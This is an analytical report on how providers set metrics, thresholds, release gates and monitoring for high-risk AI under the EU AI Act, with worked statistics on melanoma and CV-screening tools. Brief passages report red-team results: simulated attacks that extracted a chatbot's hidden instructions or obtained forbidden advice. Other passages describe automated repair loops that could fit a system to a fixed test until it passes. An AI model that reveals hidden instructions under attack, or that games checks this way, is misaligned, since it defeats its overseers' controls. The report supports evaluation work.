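Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues divide the work into four choices: which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them, and where to set the thresholds. They call these choices "techno-normative" because each is a technical step that also determines how much weight is given to harm to different people. Their example is software that checks pictures of moles for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. One such app advertised "99.8% accuracy", but melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program could score about as well by telling everyone they don't have it.

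Which of two programs performs better can depend on the metric. In an invented example, 20 of 10,000 people have melanoma. Program X finds 18 of them and wrongly flags 500 healthy people. Program Y finds 10 and wrongly flags 30.

| Metric | Program X | Program Y | A program that clears everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: correct results ÷ all results | 95.0% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Recall: melanomas found ÷ all melanomas | 90% | 50% | 0% |
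| Precision: melanomas found ÷ everyone flagged | 3.5% | 25% | none flagged |
| Balanced accuracy: average of the shares of ill and healthy people classified correctly | 92.5% | 74.8% | 50% |
| F1: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0 |

The useless program scores highest on accuracy, X on balanced accuracy, and Y on F1. A provider that wanted to sell either X or Y could find a respectable metric on which that program scores highest.

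To choose between them on the merits, someone has to decide how bad each error is. A false alarm causes anxiety and an unnecessary examination, whereas a missed melanoma may go untreated. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe one solution, which is to multiply one kind of error by a factor *U*. If a missed melanoma counts *U* times as much as a false alarm, X's errors add up to 2*U* + 500 and Y's to 10*U* + 30, so X is better if *U* is above about 59. No medical data set contains the right value of *U*, and the researchers note that some people reject the idea of weighing a patient's death against a health service's efficiency.

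A provider can also hide this decision in a formula, perhaps unintentionally. The F-score has a setting, β, that controls how much weight recall gets relative to precision. Setting β to 2 favours recall, and so finding melanomas, but Y still scores higher than X, by 0.42 to 0.15. X scores higher only when β exceeds about 5.3. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that an outsider can hardly tell from such a score which values went into it, and they recommend reporting each metric separately. The provider then needs a pass mark for each metric.

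Developers usually draw a test set with the same proportions of groups, such as men and women, as the full data set. This becomes difficult when they also want to match age, ethnicity and diagnosis, and a set that matches each trait separately can still contain hardly any Black women. If the data include several pictures of the same patient, the developers should put them all in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise they are partly testing the program on patients whose pictures were used to train it.

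Small samples cause the same uncertainty here as in comparisons between groups. X found 18 of 20 melanomas, a recall of 90%, but its true recall could plausibly be from about 70% to 97%. With a pass mark of 85%, X passes if the measured recall is used and fails if the lower end of the range is used. The Act doesn't specify which to use.

The pass mark often comes from a comparison. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues show that the software's role determines whether it should match the average dermatologist or the best one. Software that replaces a dermatologist's yearly check-up of high-risk patients should do better than the dermatologist. A lower standard may be enough if the software only gives a family doctor a second opinion. If the software does something nobody did before, there is nothing to compare it with, so the provider has to decide directly how much harm is tolerable.

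The provider could compare the CV-screening tool with recruiters, but if the recruiters' decisions are also the labels, the recruiters are right by definition and no tool can beat them. A fair comparison needs an independent standard, such as a second panel's decisions or later success in the job. Comparing the tool with its previous version is easier, but that version may have been poor. A rival product's instructions will state its accuracy on the rival's own test data, so a figure of 91% may reflect easier applications rather than a better tool.

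The two kinds of error also harm different people. If the tool selects someone unsuitable, the employer wastes an interview, but if it overlooks someone suitable, that person loses the chance of a job and the employer will probably never notice. Since the employer is the customer, the provider has a commercial reason to care more about the first kind of error.

### What counts as an acceptable risk

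Acceptable risk is harder to define than accuracy. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, but *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) finds no official method for calculating it, either in the Commission's original impact assessment or in its later guidelines. The draft European standard on risk management doesn't set an acceptable level either.

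The probability depends on which event the provider counts. If the CV-screening tool misreads one application in 10,000 so badly that it rejects a good candidate, the risk per application is 0.01%. Over 50,000 applications a year, the probability that it wrongly rejects at least one good candidate this way is more than 99%.

The probability of a rare harm is also hard to estimate. A provider that has tested 300 applications and seen no serious error might report a probability of zero, but that result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 1%. Gasiola and colleagues point out that treating "never observed" as "zero" rewards providers for collecting little data.

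The severity of a harm has no natural unit. Courts sometimes award money for a violated right, as when the EU's General Court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred abroad. But Gasiola and colleagues consider money an unsuitable measure for harm to freedom of expression or the rule of law. They suggest ranking harms from low to very high instead, as courts do implicitly whenever they decide that one right outweighs another.

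The provider then has to combine probability and severity. Multiplying them gives the expected harm, but an extremely severe harm can then receive almost no weight if it is unlikely enough. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act implies considering severity first and probability only afterwards. They cite the ban on live facial recognition by police in public places, which, apart from its exceptions, applies however unlikely harm is in a given case. This is a reasonable inference from how the Act classifies systems, but it is less certain that the same order applies to the provider's own calculation under Article 9.

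Gasiola and colleagues call the danger "risk hacking", where a provider picks whichever interpretation makes its system look safe. An example in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), offered as a model of statistical argument, shows how easily this could happen. An organisation sets itself a risk threshold of 0.25 and considers its system acceptable because it scores 0.18. An outsider can't assess that conclusion without knowing how the organisation arrived at both numbers. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations, which would at least expose a result that depends on one favourable definition.

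### The argument over fixed numbers

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that "prescriptive metrics or uniform thresholds cannot work". High-risk systems range from exam grading to surgical robots, and experts have not agreed on tolerable error rates or trade-offs in most of these fields. EU product law also keeps technical detail out of legislation because numerical limits become outdated. A minimum accuracy that was ambitious when the Act became law in 2024 could be easy to meet by the time its high-risk rules apply.

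These are good reasons not to set a single number for everything, but they are weaker reasons not to set a separate number for each narrow use, which an authority could revise every year or two. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) want authorities to set such numbers. Their model is aviation, where a safety-critical function such as flight control may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing per hour. Experts chose that figure over decades of deliberation, and Levy and Perl compare it to a speed limit, which also reflects how many accidents a society will accept.

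In their procedure, an authority first sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions in which it applies. The developer, or an outside tester, then runs the system on many varied inputs and calculates an upper limit for its true failure rate. The system passes only if that limit is no higher than the authority's figure. The tester doesn't need to see inside the model and can repeat the test after every update. For the CV-screening tool, an authority might rule that harmless changes to a CV's layout or wording may reverse the result in no more than 1% of cases.

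Levy and Perl illustrate this with an emergency braking system that has to recognise pedestrians despite glare, a scratched lens or a noisy sensor. They present it as a proof of concept and do not certify a real product. Their one-in-a-billion figure, taken from aviation, is unrealistic. They use Hoeffding's inequality, which gives the number of tests as ln(1/*a*) ÷ (2*m*²), where *m* is the margin of error and *a* is the accepted chance of being wrong. With *a* at 1%, a margin of one in a billion requires about 2.3 billion billion test images. A margin of two percentage points requires about 5,800, which many providers could manage. Fixed numbers can therefore be tested for ordinary error rates, but not at the level of safety that makes aviation an attractive model.

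The method also leaves out fairness, as Levy and Perl acknowledge. A tool could give stable results for every CV, however the applicant formats it, and still reject most of the suitable women.

Even for one use, whether a fixed number makes sense depends on the metric. Precision depends on the share of applicants who are suitable, which is why it was 84% for one group and 67% for the other in the earlier example. This share also differs between employers, so a legal minimum of 75% for precision would allow the tool at one company and ban it at another. A minimum for recall would avoid this problem, but it would mean little unless every provider defined "suitable" the same way.

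The case against self-set thresholds is strongest where a provider's interests conflict with those of the people it tests. A strict threshold can delay a sale, and no outside body has to approve a lenient one beforehand. Supporters of open thresholds can reply that the provider must justify its metrics in the technical file, that authorities can demand to see it, and that fines are high. These safeguards work if the authority has the expertise to challenge the justification. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues themselves consider building that expertise critical.

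Equality bodies, the public institutions that help victims of discrimination, face this difficulty. In *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias*, a guide for these bodies, Mittelstadt (2024) considers it "difficult if not impossible" to turn the courts' vague phrases, such as "far more" or "almost exclusively women", into numbers. Suppose an equality body obtains the CV-screening tool's file and finds selection rates of 38% and 24%, along with the provider's own limit of 15 percentage points. The 14-point gap is within that limit, so the tool passes. The Act has no standard for judging whether 15 points was too generous, so the equality body has to argue the case under discrimination law.

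Mittelstadt still advises equality bodies against looking for one set of tests to apply to all systems. They should instead insist that providers search for gaps across many groups, including small and overlapping ones, and use several fairness measures. That would produce better evidence and make "fairness hacking" harder, but it would not establish when a provider should stop a release.

Most objections to fixed numbers concern the threshold. They apply less to a common metric and common test data, which would let buyers and authorities compare products even if each provider still chose its own threshold.

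### Benchmarks under Article 15(2)

Article 15(2) of the Act, in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires the Commission to "encourage, as appropriate" the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, together with metrology authorities (the bodies responsible for measurement standards) and others. A benchmark is a shared test, usually a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. One for CV-screening tools might contain 10,000 applications rated by several independent panels, so that a score of 88% from one provider could be compared with 91% from another.

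The paragraph covers how to measure accuracy and robustness but leaves open how much of either is enough. It requires the Commission only to encourage this work and sets no deadline. Early in 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found it uncertain whether anyone was developing benchmarks for accuracy and robustness. The Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, had started on the groundwork. Its *AI benchmarking* (2025) reviews the literature, identifies nine challenges for existing AI benchmarks and suggests policies to address them. In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre (2025) also released six outside studies on classifying and assessing AI models, but these concern general-purpose models, not high-risk systems, and the Act covers general-purpose models in a separate chapter.

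A public benchmark has its own weaknesses. Providers can train on it, and a good score may drop when the questions change slightly. Levy and Perl cite research in which leading language models switched between refusing and answering harmful requests in 5% to 20% of cases after minor changes to the wording. A CV benchmark would also need labels, and whoever wrote them would decide for the whole industry what makes a good applicant.

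### How often providers leave the threshold out

A threshold that a provider sets itself at least gives an inspector something to question, but some organisations have none. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a study from the travel-technology company Amadeus, sorts the technical gaps in organisations' answers to AI Act questionnaires into 20 types. One is "threshold underspecification", where a team measures its system's performance but has not defined what result would be acceptable.

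The sample was 41 answers about nine AI systems, including ranking, vision and text-generating systems. A compliance specialist and an AI engineer labelled the answers and found 37 gaps. Three systems lacked a proper threshold: one that predicts numerical values, one that generates content and one that ranks. The ranking system also had missing or unsuitable metrics.

A sample of nine is too small to show how common the problem is. The count of three may also be too low, because eight of the systems had only three or four answers each, spread over accuracy, robustness, logging and human oversight. The answers came from questionnaires, so a threshold could exist in a file that nobody mentioned.

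Driouich and colleagues are also strict about what counts as a threshold. They require an absolute figure, so they count "better than baseline" as a missing threshold. Article 9(8) doesn't clearly require an absolute figure. A provider has arguably defined a threshold if it writes down in advance which older model it will use as the baseline, which data it will test on, and by how many points the new model must win. "Better than baseline" on its own specifies none of these.

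The main purpose of the study was to test software that finds such gaps automatically. The software searches the answers for phrases that signal a gap and passes ambiguous ones to a language model. It found 87% of the gaps the experts had identified, and 80% of the gaps it reported were correct, for an F1 of 0.83. The best alternative, GPT-4o with a few worked examples, reached 0.53. Nearly a quarter of the software's errors came from answers that described both missing thresholds and missing monitoring, where it sometimes overlooked one.

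Software like this can detect a missing threshold but does not assess whether an existing one is any good. Simple checklists have the same limitation. *Article 15*, a checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, has a yes-or-no question on whether the provider has documented the system's accuracy, error rates and limits. The maker of Program Y could truthfully answer yes even though the program misses half of all melanomas.

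## Automated checks before release

A provider that sets its own threshold has to apply it to every version it releases, and a release gate does this automatically. To turn a legal duty into a gate, the provider splits the article into smaller requirements, chooses a check for each, declares a threshold, runs the checks on every version, and stores the results as evidence.

For the CV-screening tool, the provider could start from the duty in Article 10(2)(f) to examine its data for bias. It could read this duty broadly and derive a narrower requirement that suitable applicants from groups A and B should have a similar chance of selection. The check runs the tool on a stored set of labelled applications and compares the share of suitable applicants it selects from each group. The provider decides that a gap above five percentage points blocks the release. For each version, the pipeline repeats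 the comparison and saves the result with the version number, the threshold and a digital fingerprint of the test data. Running the check and saving the record are routine software engineering, but choosing the requirement, the measure and the threshold takes legal judgement.

### Splitting the law into checks

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) groups the legal duties for high-risk systems under 11 headings, such as robustness, transparency and fairness. It divides these into 48 smaller requirements and lists 66 activities for verifying them, taken mainly from international standards, an auditors' manual, the GDPR and scientific papers. For example, one requirement under robustness is resistance to attacks. The matching activity is red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system fail.

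Each of the 66 activities is either a test, which measures how a system behaves, or a control, which examines procedures, documents and safeguards. Only 13 are tests. A pipeline can check some of the controls, such as whether every model has a model card, but others have little to do with any particular version of a system, such as whether the company has an independent ethics committee. The labels don't reliably show what software can check. For example, Buscemi and colleagues count a manual override as a control, although an engineer can test one by starting the system and trying to take over.

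Five of the 66 activities concern fairness. One is to verify that "fairness metrics are applied across protected groups", but it does not specify which metric to use or what result is acceptable, so a provider could pass by choosing whichever measure favoured its tool. The part on data governance begins with the Article 10 requirement that data be representative and free of errors, but its nine activities cover privacy, security and traceability. Gaps in representation are covered under fairness, and no activity measures how many errors the data contain.

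Buscemi and colleagues illustrate the mapping with a system they are analysing with the Swedish vehicle maker Scania. It monitors data traffic inside a vehicle and raises an alarm when the traffic looks like a cyberattack. Several entries lead to concrete checks. For instance, the developers ran early models under heavy simulated traffic and attacked the system with manipulated messages. The entry on performance lists detection rate, delay under heavy traffic and robustness to noise but gives no threshold for any of them, so an engineer could use it to write the measuring code but not to decide whether the system passes.

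The case also provides little information about fairness between people. The developers balanced their data across attacks, which makes sense for software that reads network messages but doesn't help with a hiring tool. Buscemi and colleagues expect particular industries to add their own metrics to the mapping.

Documentation duties are easier to convert into engineering checks. Młodawski and Wolniak (2025) turn every clause of Annex IV into checklists and text templates for small teams, designed to fit the version-control software the teams already use for their code.

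### Governance-as-Code

*Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) covers the thresholds and the evidence in a framework of 43 criteria, each of which software can check as pass or fail. Paul and Nandy wrote it for generative AI because they consider Articles 8 to 15 a poor fit for systems that produce text. A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, and there is often no single correct answer to compare its output with.

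| Module | Criteria | Articles | What it checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data lineage | 7 | 10, 11, 53 | Where the data came from |
| Risk registry | 8 | 9 | Whether changes to the system trigger a new risk review |
| Robustness testing | 9 | 15 | How the system withstands simulated attacks |
| Output monitoring | 5 | 10, 13 | Whether answers differ between groups of people |
| Oversight hooks | 7 | 14 | Which actions need human approval or review |
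| Audit logging | 7 | 12 | Whether the logs are complete and protected from tampering |

The data and risk modules run before deployment. Robustness testing and output monitoring form the deployment gate, and the last two modules run while the system is in use. Paul and Nandy wrote the criteria in Rego, a language for rules that software enforces. Each run produces a record linked to the relevant article, so an inspector could retrieve every record on Article 14 with one search.

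The data module sets different requirements for each layer of a system. A company that builds a chatbot on another company's language model cannot document the text that model learned from. Article 53 requires the model's maker to publish a summary of that text, so the criterion only checks that the summary exists and that software can read it. The company must document the data it controls. It must record the source of each of its own training examples and who labelled it, and keep a fingerprint of the whole collection of documents that the chatbot looks up, so that any change can be detected. This division is fair to the company, but a useless summary would still pass the check.

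### A threshold based on the provider's own claim

To turn the "appropriate" robustness of Article 15 into a number, Paul and Nandy use this rule:

threshold = the larger of (floor) and (baseline − tolerance)

The baseline is the level of robustness the provider claimed in its technical documentation, and the tolerance is the largest drop from that level the provider will accept. The floor is a minimum for the field, taken from a published benchmark or, once one exists, a harmonised standard. If the floor is 85% of simulated attacks resisted and the tolerance is three percentage points, a provider that claimed 95% must reach 92%.

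The pipeline records all three numbers with their sources, so an assessor can see how the provider set the threshold and dispute it. When a standard or a court ruling supplies a better figure, the provider can change one setting instead of rewriting the test.

However, the rule makes it easier to pass by claiming less. A provider that claimed only 87% must reach the 85% floor, because three points below its claim is 84%. Its system passes if it resists 86% of attacks, while the first provider's system fails with 91%, so the gate would block the more robust system. Providers have some reason to claim more, since their robustness figures also go into the instructions that customers read, but only if customers compare those figures.

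Robustness could also decline gradually. Article 11 requires the provider to keep its documentation up to date. If the provider releases a version that scores 92% and updates its file, the next version needs to score only 89%, and the one after that 86%. Keeping the figure from the original conformity assessment as a permanent baseline would prevent this.

Paul and Nandy also have the pipeline check that the threshold is no lower than the floor. This check adds nothing if the software has calculated the threshold by their rule, because the rule takes the larger of two numbers, one of which is the floor. The check could catch only a threshold entered by hand. The floor is therefore the only real protection against a modest claim, and the provider also chooses the benchmark behind it until a standard or an authority sets one.

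### Testing generated advice for bias

An ordinary fairness measure needs a result to count, such as an invitation to an interview. A chatbot that gives financial advice produces paragraphs, and it might treat people unequally by encouraging some to invest and warning others off. Paul and Nandy measure eight features of each answer:

- how positive the advice is
- whether it stresses caution or opportunity
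- how often it uses hedging words such as "might"
- how many direct instructions it gives
- how difficult the text is to read
- how many claims it makes per 100 tokens (words or parts of words)
- how often it adds a disclaimer or refuses to answer
- how many explicit figures it offers

The test keeps the question the same and changes one detail about the person asking, such as age, income, nationality or apparent gender. For each feature, a statistical test estimates the p-value, which is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if the detail had no effect. Running eight tests makes a false positive more likely, so Paul and Nandy apply the Holm correction. At a 5% significance level, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05 ÷ 8, or about 0.006, to count as significant, the next smallest must be below 0.05 ÷ 7, and so on. The system passes if no feature differs significantly.

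Passing does not show that the system treats people equally, because the result depends on how many questions the provider asks, and a provider can pass by asking fewer. Suppose the chatbot refuses five of 50 questions from men and ten of 50 from women. The p-value is about 0.16, so this feature passes. If it instead refuses 50 of 500 questions from men and 100 of 500 from women, the rates are the same but the p-value is about 0.00001, so the feature fails.

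The test can also fail a system that treats people properly, because it detects differences in tone but cannot determine whether they are justified. A good adviser would probably recommend more caution to a 75-year-old with a small pension than to a 30-year-old with a high salary. Discrimination law allows such reasons for treating people differently, at least in principle, and income isn't a protected characteristic in the EU directives.

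Paul and Nandy acknowledge that the eight features simplify the problem and will miss biases they do not measure. If the chatbot suggested an interest rate of 5% to men and 7% to women in otherwise identical words, each answer would contain the same number of figures, and all eight measures would miss the difference.

### The two case studies

Paul and Nandy tried the framework on two company systems and compared the results with an audit by legal and engineering experts. They classed the first system, an advisory chatbot that handled 12,000 queries a day, as high-risk. The second generated 3,500 marketing texts a day and was limited-risk.

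The framework found all eight problems that the experts had confirmed in the chatbot. Of 200 simulated attacks, 23% extracted the chatbot's hidden instructions and 8% obtained advice that it was not allowed to give. The company could not name a source for a third of its 42,000 training examples. Across 500 test questions that differed only in details about the user, three of the eight text features varied significantly. The balance of caution and opportunity and the number of direct instructions varied most. The framework also found that the chatbot drifted after changes to its documents and that staff reviewed only a tiny sample of its answers.

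The framework also matched all four findings on the marketing system. For example, the system's texts had no machine-readable mark. Its safety filter stopped 99.2% of openly harmful texts but let through 34% of misleading texts that were technically true.

The experts spent 72 hours auditing the chatbot by hand and 18 hours auditing it with the framework. People spent 14 of those 18 hours reviewing failures that the software had flagged, so the automation mainly saved the work of collecting evidence. The checks add about 45 minutes to each release, a considerable delay for a team that releases several times a day.

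The time saving is plausible, but the perfect match is weaker evidence than it seems. Paul and Nandy point out that the study covered only two systems and that they judged failures by their own reading of the Act. They do not report whether they wrote the criteria before seeing the experts' findings. If they wrote them afterward, the match would be less impressive. Both systems had many faults, so the study cannot show how often the framework would wrongly fail a good one.

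The legal basis of some findings is also doubtful. Three of the four problems in the marketing system relate to Articles 10, 11 and 15, which apply only to high-risk systems. Those three may be worth fixing, but only the fourth, the missing mark, would breach the Act.

Paul and Nandy report that attacks on the chatbot succeeded too often to meet the robustness threshold. But the case study, which is the framework's main example, doesn't give the floor, baseline or tolerance that the framework is designed to disclose. The company had never tested the chatbot against attacks, so it is unclear what baseline it could have documented.

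### How often a fairness gate is wrong

Some published pipelines use a fixed limit on fairness gaps. *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026) describes one that blocks deployment if the gap in selection rates, or in a second measure based on error rates, exceeds 0.05 (five percentage points). In *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026), the limit can vary by field, and a version that exceeds it goes back to the team with examples of the problem. A reviewer may approve it only after it passes a new test.

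A gate of this kind makes errors even if the limit is right, because it judges a tool by a sample of applicants. Suppose the test set consists of the applicants from the earlier example, with 400 suitable people in group A and 100 in group B. A new version of the tool would select 80% of suitable applicants from either group if it could process an unlimited number of them. In a test set of this size, the two shares will usually differ a little by chance. The typical size of that difference, called the standard error, is:

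√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 400 + 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100) = 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points

The five-point limit is only 1.12 standard errors from zero. If we approximate chance differences with a bell curve (the normal approximation), the gate will block this perfectly equal tool about 26% of the time.

Suppose the tool selects 80% of suitable applicants from group A and 70% from group B. The standard error of the measured gap is then five points, so the five-point limit is one standard error below the true gap of ten points. The tool will therefore pass about 16% of the time. If the true gap is exactly five points, it will pass about half the time.

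| Suitable applicants in the test set | Equal tool blocked | Tool with a ten-point gap passes |
|---|---|---|
| 400 from A, 100 from B | 26% | 16% |
| 250 from A, 250 from B | 16% | 10% |
| 1,200 from A, 300 from B | 5% | 4% |

The second row has the same total as the first. Adding people from the smaller group helps more than adding people from the larger one, because the smaller group contributes most of the uncertainty. Tripling the whole test set reduces both errors to about 5%, but the provider needs 4,500 labelled applications instead of 1,500 and would have to pay recruiters to assess many of them.

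Repeated testing makes these errors more serious. If a team submits five versions, all with the same ten-point gap, and tests each on fresh data, the probability that at least one passes is about 58%. Reusing one test set avoids the chance variation that comes with each new sample, but *A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps* (2021) warns that developers who see each result may end up adjusting their model to the test set. The tool would then do well on those 1,500 applicants without becoming fairer to anyone else.

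*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš et al., 2019) describes a release-testing system in which the developer sets both the limit and how reliable the verdict must be. One example allows an error of one percentage point in accuracy with 99.9% reliability, using about 2,000 labels per test. Hoeffding's inequality, which Levy and Perl used for their aviation-style thresholds, would require about 34,500 labels for the same guarantee. The example concerns overall accuracy, and a comparison between groups is harder because it depends on the size of the smallest group.

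### Allowing for an uncertain result

A better check would account for uncertainty instead of just comparing a measured value with the limit. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) explains that the usual significance test is unsuitable for this because it only checks whether the data rule out a gap of zero, and its result depends heavily on the size of the test set.

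They recommend an equivalence test, a method that drug regulators use to show that two medicines work alike. The provider must present enough evidence to reject the starting assumption that the gap is too large. The engineer calculates a 90% confidence interval, a range of values for the true gap that are reasonably compatible with the data. The system passes if the whole interval is within the limit and fails if the whole interval is outside it. Otherwise the verdict is "insufficient information", which does not count as a pass.

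Suppose a version of the CV-screening tool selects 80% of the 400 suitable applicants in group A and 72% of the 100 in group B. The measured gap is eight points, and the 90% interval runs from about zero to 16 points. Three rules give three different answers:

| Rule | What it asks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simple gate | Is the measured gap above five points? | Yes, so block the release |
| Significance test | Do the data rule out a gap of zero? | No (p = 0.10), so no significant difference |
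| Equivalence test | Is the whole interval within five points? | No, but it is not wholly outside either, so insufficient information |

A provider could report the second result as "no evidence of bias", which would be true but misleading. The equivalence test suits the AI Act better, because the Act puts the burden of demonstrating compliance on the provider.

But the equivalence test needs much more data. With this test set and a selection rate of 80% in both groups, the interval extends about 7.4 points either side of the measured gap, so even a tool with a measured gap of zero could not pass a five-point limit. To give a tool with no true gap an 80% chance of passing, the provider would need roughly 10,300 applications, about seven times as many as it has. These would include only about 200 people from a minority that makes up 2% of applicants, and fewer who are suitable. The usual result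 for such groups would therefore be "insufficient information". Huang and Hooker recommend deciding in advance what to do in that case, for example collecting more data.

*A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) provides formulas for planning such tests. Suppose an outside auditor, testing at the 5% significance level, wants an 80% chance of showing that a gap exceeds five points when it is really ten. With the example's ratio of two applicants from A to one from B, the auditor would need about 11,800 applicants. Drawing about 3,300 from A and 5,300 from B would reduce the total to about 8,600.

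The auditor and the provider also have reason to worry about different errors. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, distinguish certifying a violation from screening for one. An authority that accuses a company needs strong evidence that the gap exceeds the limit, so its test should rarely produce a false accusation. A screening test should miss few problems, even if it raises more false alarms. A release gate is closer to screening, because a false alarm takes some of the developers' time while a missed gap affects applicants. A provider that used the authority's test as its gate would release the tool in the example above, since an interval starting at zero does not establish a gap above five points.

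The choice of statistical formula can also change the result of a check, so a gate should record its formula as well as its threshold. Huang and Hooker tested whether 34 car insurers in Illinois used a pricing factor that partly stood in for an area's racial make-up. The standard formula flagged none of them. It treats two calculations on the same prices as independent, which exaggerates the uncertainty. With a corrected formula, all 34 results were statistically significant, and 16 also exceeded the researchers' threshold for a meaningful effect. The prices were quotes for a single driver profile, and the researchers compared postal areas rather than individual customers, so the results do not prove that any particular insurer discriminated.

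### Software that repairs the system

Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, want to automate repairs as well as checks. They argue that AI systems change so quickly that a manual assessment may be out of date by the time assessors finish it. They propose two programs that run throughout a system's life. The Inspector examines the system and reports any breach of the law. The Mechanic then tries to fix the breach, for instance by correcting the data or retraining the model, and the Inspector checks again. They repeat this until the Inspector finds no breach.

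Marino and Lane's paper is a blueprint that specifies what each program would have to do. The Inspector needs complete, current and verifiable information about the system. It must identify which data set is at fault and which provision that data set breaches, because the Mechanic could do little with an overall score. The Mechanic needs a tool for every possible breach and must limit the side effects of its repairs, such as a loss of accuracy. To measure progress, Marino and Lane propose a collection of complete AI systems, including their data, code and documents, in which legal experts have marked every breach.

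They also suggest that different organisations could run the two programs, with the provider running the Mechanic and an auditor or authority running the Inspector. This would reduce the conflict of interest in internal control.

Repeating the cycle until the system passes is risky when the check is unreliable. If the Mechanic made harmless changes and tested each version on new data, a tool with a ten-point gap would eventually pass the five-point gate by luck. If the test set were fixed, the Mechanic could fit the tool to it much faster than human developers would. The Inspector would need secret or regularly renewed test data, a limit on the number of attempts, and a stricter standard after each failure.

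Some repairs could also cause new legal problems. Lowering the cut-off for one group may be the quickest way to close a gap in selection rates, but it could amount to direct discrimination against the other. A repair could also be a substantial modification, which requires a new conformity assessment. If that assessment is manual, automating the repair saves little time.

Marino and Lane admit that their programme depends on the contested assumption that experts can objectively label a system compliant or non-compliant. They write that if the law has real grey areas, the value of the whole approach is threatened.

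### Duties that resist automation

An earlier experiment in *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on that assumption. A language model wrote 120 excerpts of technical documentation for invented high-risk systems, including hiring tools. Each excerpt concerned Article 9, 10, 12, 14 or 15 of the Act. Three people with legal training then rated each excerpt from 1 (very probably not compliant) to 5 (very probably compliant).

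The raters' agreement was moderate, at 0.65 (1 is perfect agreement). They disagreed most about Article 10 on data and Article 15 on accuracy and robustness. In one case about credit scoring and risk management, two raters gave the highest rating and the third gave the lowest. Part of the disagreement came from two raters who were consistently strict or lenient. Without them, the agreement would have been 0.79.

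The team also gave the excerpts to ten language models. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the median human rating on all but seven excerpts. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better, but the experts whose ratings they are compared against would still disagree with each other. A model also reads only what the provider has written, so it could give a high rating to a well-phrased false statement about the data.

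Simpler tools tend to leave out the duties that are difficult to check. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman et al., 2026) examined 12 publicly available tools, most of them online questionnaires. Ten covered the rules on which systems are prohibited or high-risk, but only four or five covered each of Articles 9 to 15, which set requirements for high-risk systems. A few questions can establish whether software ranks job applicants, but not whether its training data are good enough. One chatbot-based checker classified a system as prohibited, then as high-risk after the user objected. Tao and colleagues warn that relying on such tools may give companies a false sense of compliance.

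Paul and Nandy deliberately leave several duties out of their framework. They assume someone has already decided whether a system is high-risk, because this is a legal judgement. They also exclude the company's quality management, the conformity assessment procedure and registration in the EU database. Software can help with these, for example by checking that a registration number exists, but they concern the organisation more than any particular version of its product.

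Providers can only partly test human oversight before release. A pipeline can test the override and stop functions, but not whether busy recruiters will notice a bad recommendation or whether their employer will give them time to check. Providers can run trials with recruiters, but not for every release, and the results may not apply to another employer.

Checking whether a risk is acceptable under Article 9 is even harder to automate. A gate can compare a measured risk with a limit and block a release that lacks a signed justification. But it would accept even a careless justification unless a person or another model judged the text. The experts in the AIReg-Bench experiment sometimes reached opposite conclusions when they made such judgments.

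## Monitoring after release

A version of the CV-screening tool that passes every release gate can still get worse in use, because applicants and jobs change even when the model does not. The AI Act therefore requires the provider to keep checking the system after sale and gives the deployer part of that work. It also requires a new assessment when the system changes too much, but no article specifies how much drift (change over time in inputs, outputs or error rates) obliges anyone to act.

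### The duty to monitor

Article 72 requires every provider of a high-risk system to set up post-market monitoring. The provider must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, so waiting for customers to complain is not enough. It must also use the data to evaluate whether the system still complies (*Article 72*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). The monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks.

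Monitoring should, where relevant, include the system's interaction with other AI systems, as the European Commission's *Recital 155* explains. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE, gives an example from a hospital. One program rates each patient's risk before surgery. A second program, from another company, uses that rating to set how easily its alarm goes off after surgery. If the first company recalibrates its ratings, the second program may start to miss patients who are deteriorating, even though its own software hasn't changed. The second program's provider would need to monitor the incoming ratings as well as its own software.

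The provider must write a monitoring plan and include it in the technical file. Under the original Act, the Commission had to adopt a binding template for this plan by 2 February 2026, as the older text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX* shows. The Omnibus replaced that duty with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for Annex III systems start to apply. In the preamble, the European Union justifies the change on the grounds that providers can now fit monitoring to their own organisation. The Commission lists the guidelines as still in preparation, so a provider that writes its plan in December 2026 has no official model to follow.

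*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) recommends that a monitoring plan specify what data the provider collects, which values trigger an investigation and which trigger a correction. For the CV-screening tool, the plan might require a weekly comparison of selection rates, an investigation if the gap between two groups exceeds 10 percentage points, and a return to the previous version if the gap stays above 15 points for a month. The provider would choose these numbers itself. Bisconti and Galisai doubt that a general standard could supply them, because a miss rate acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis.

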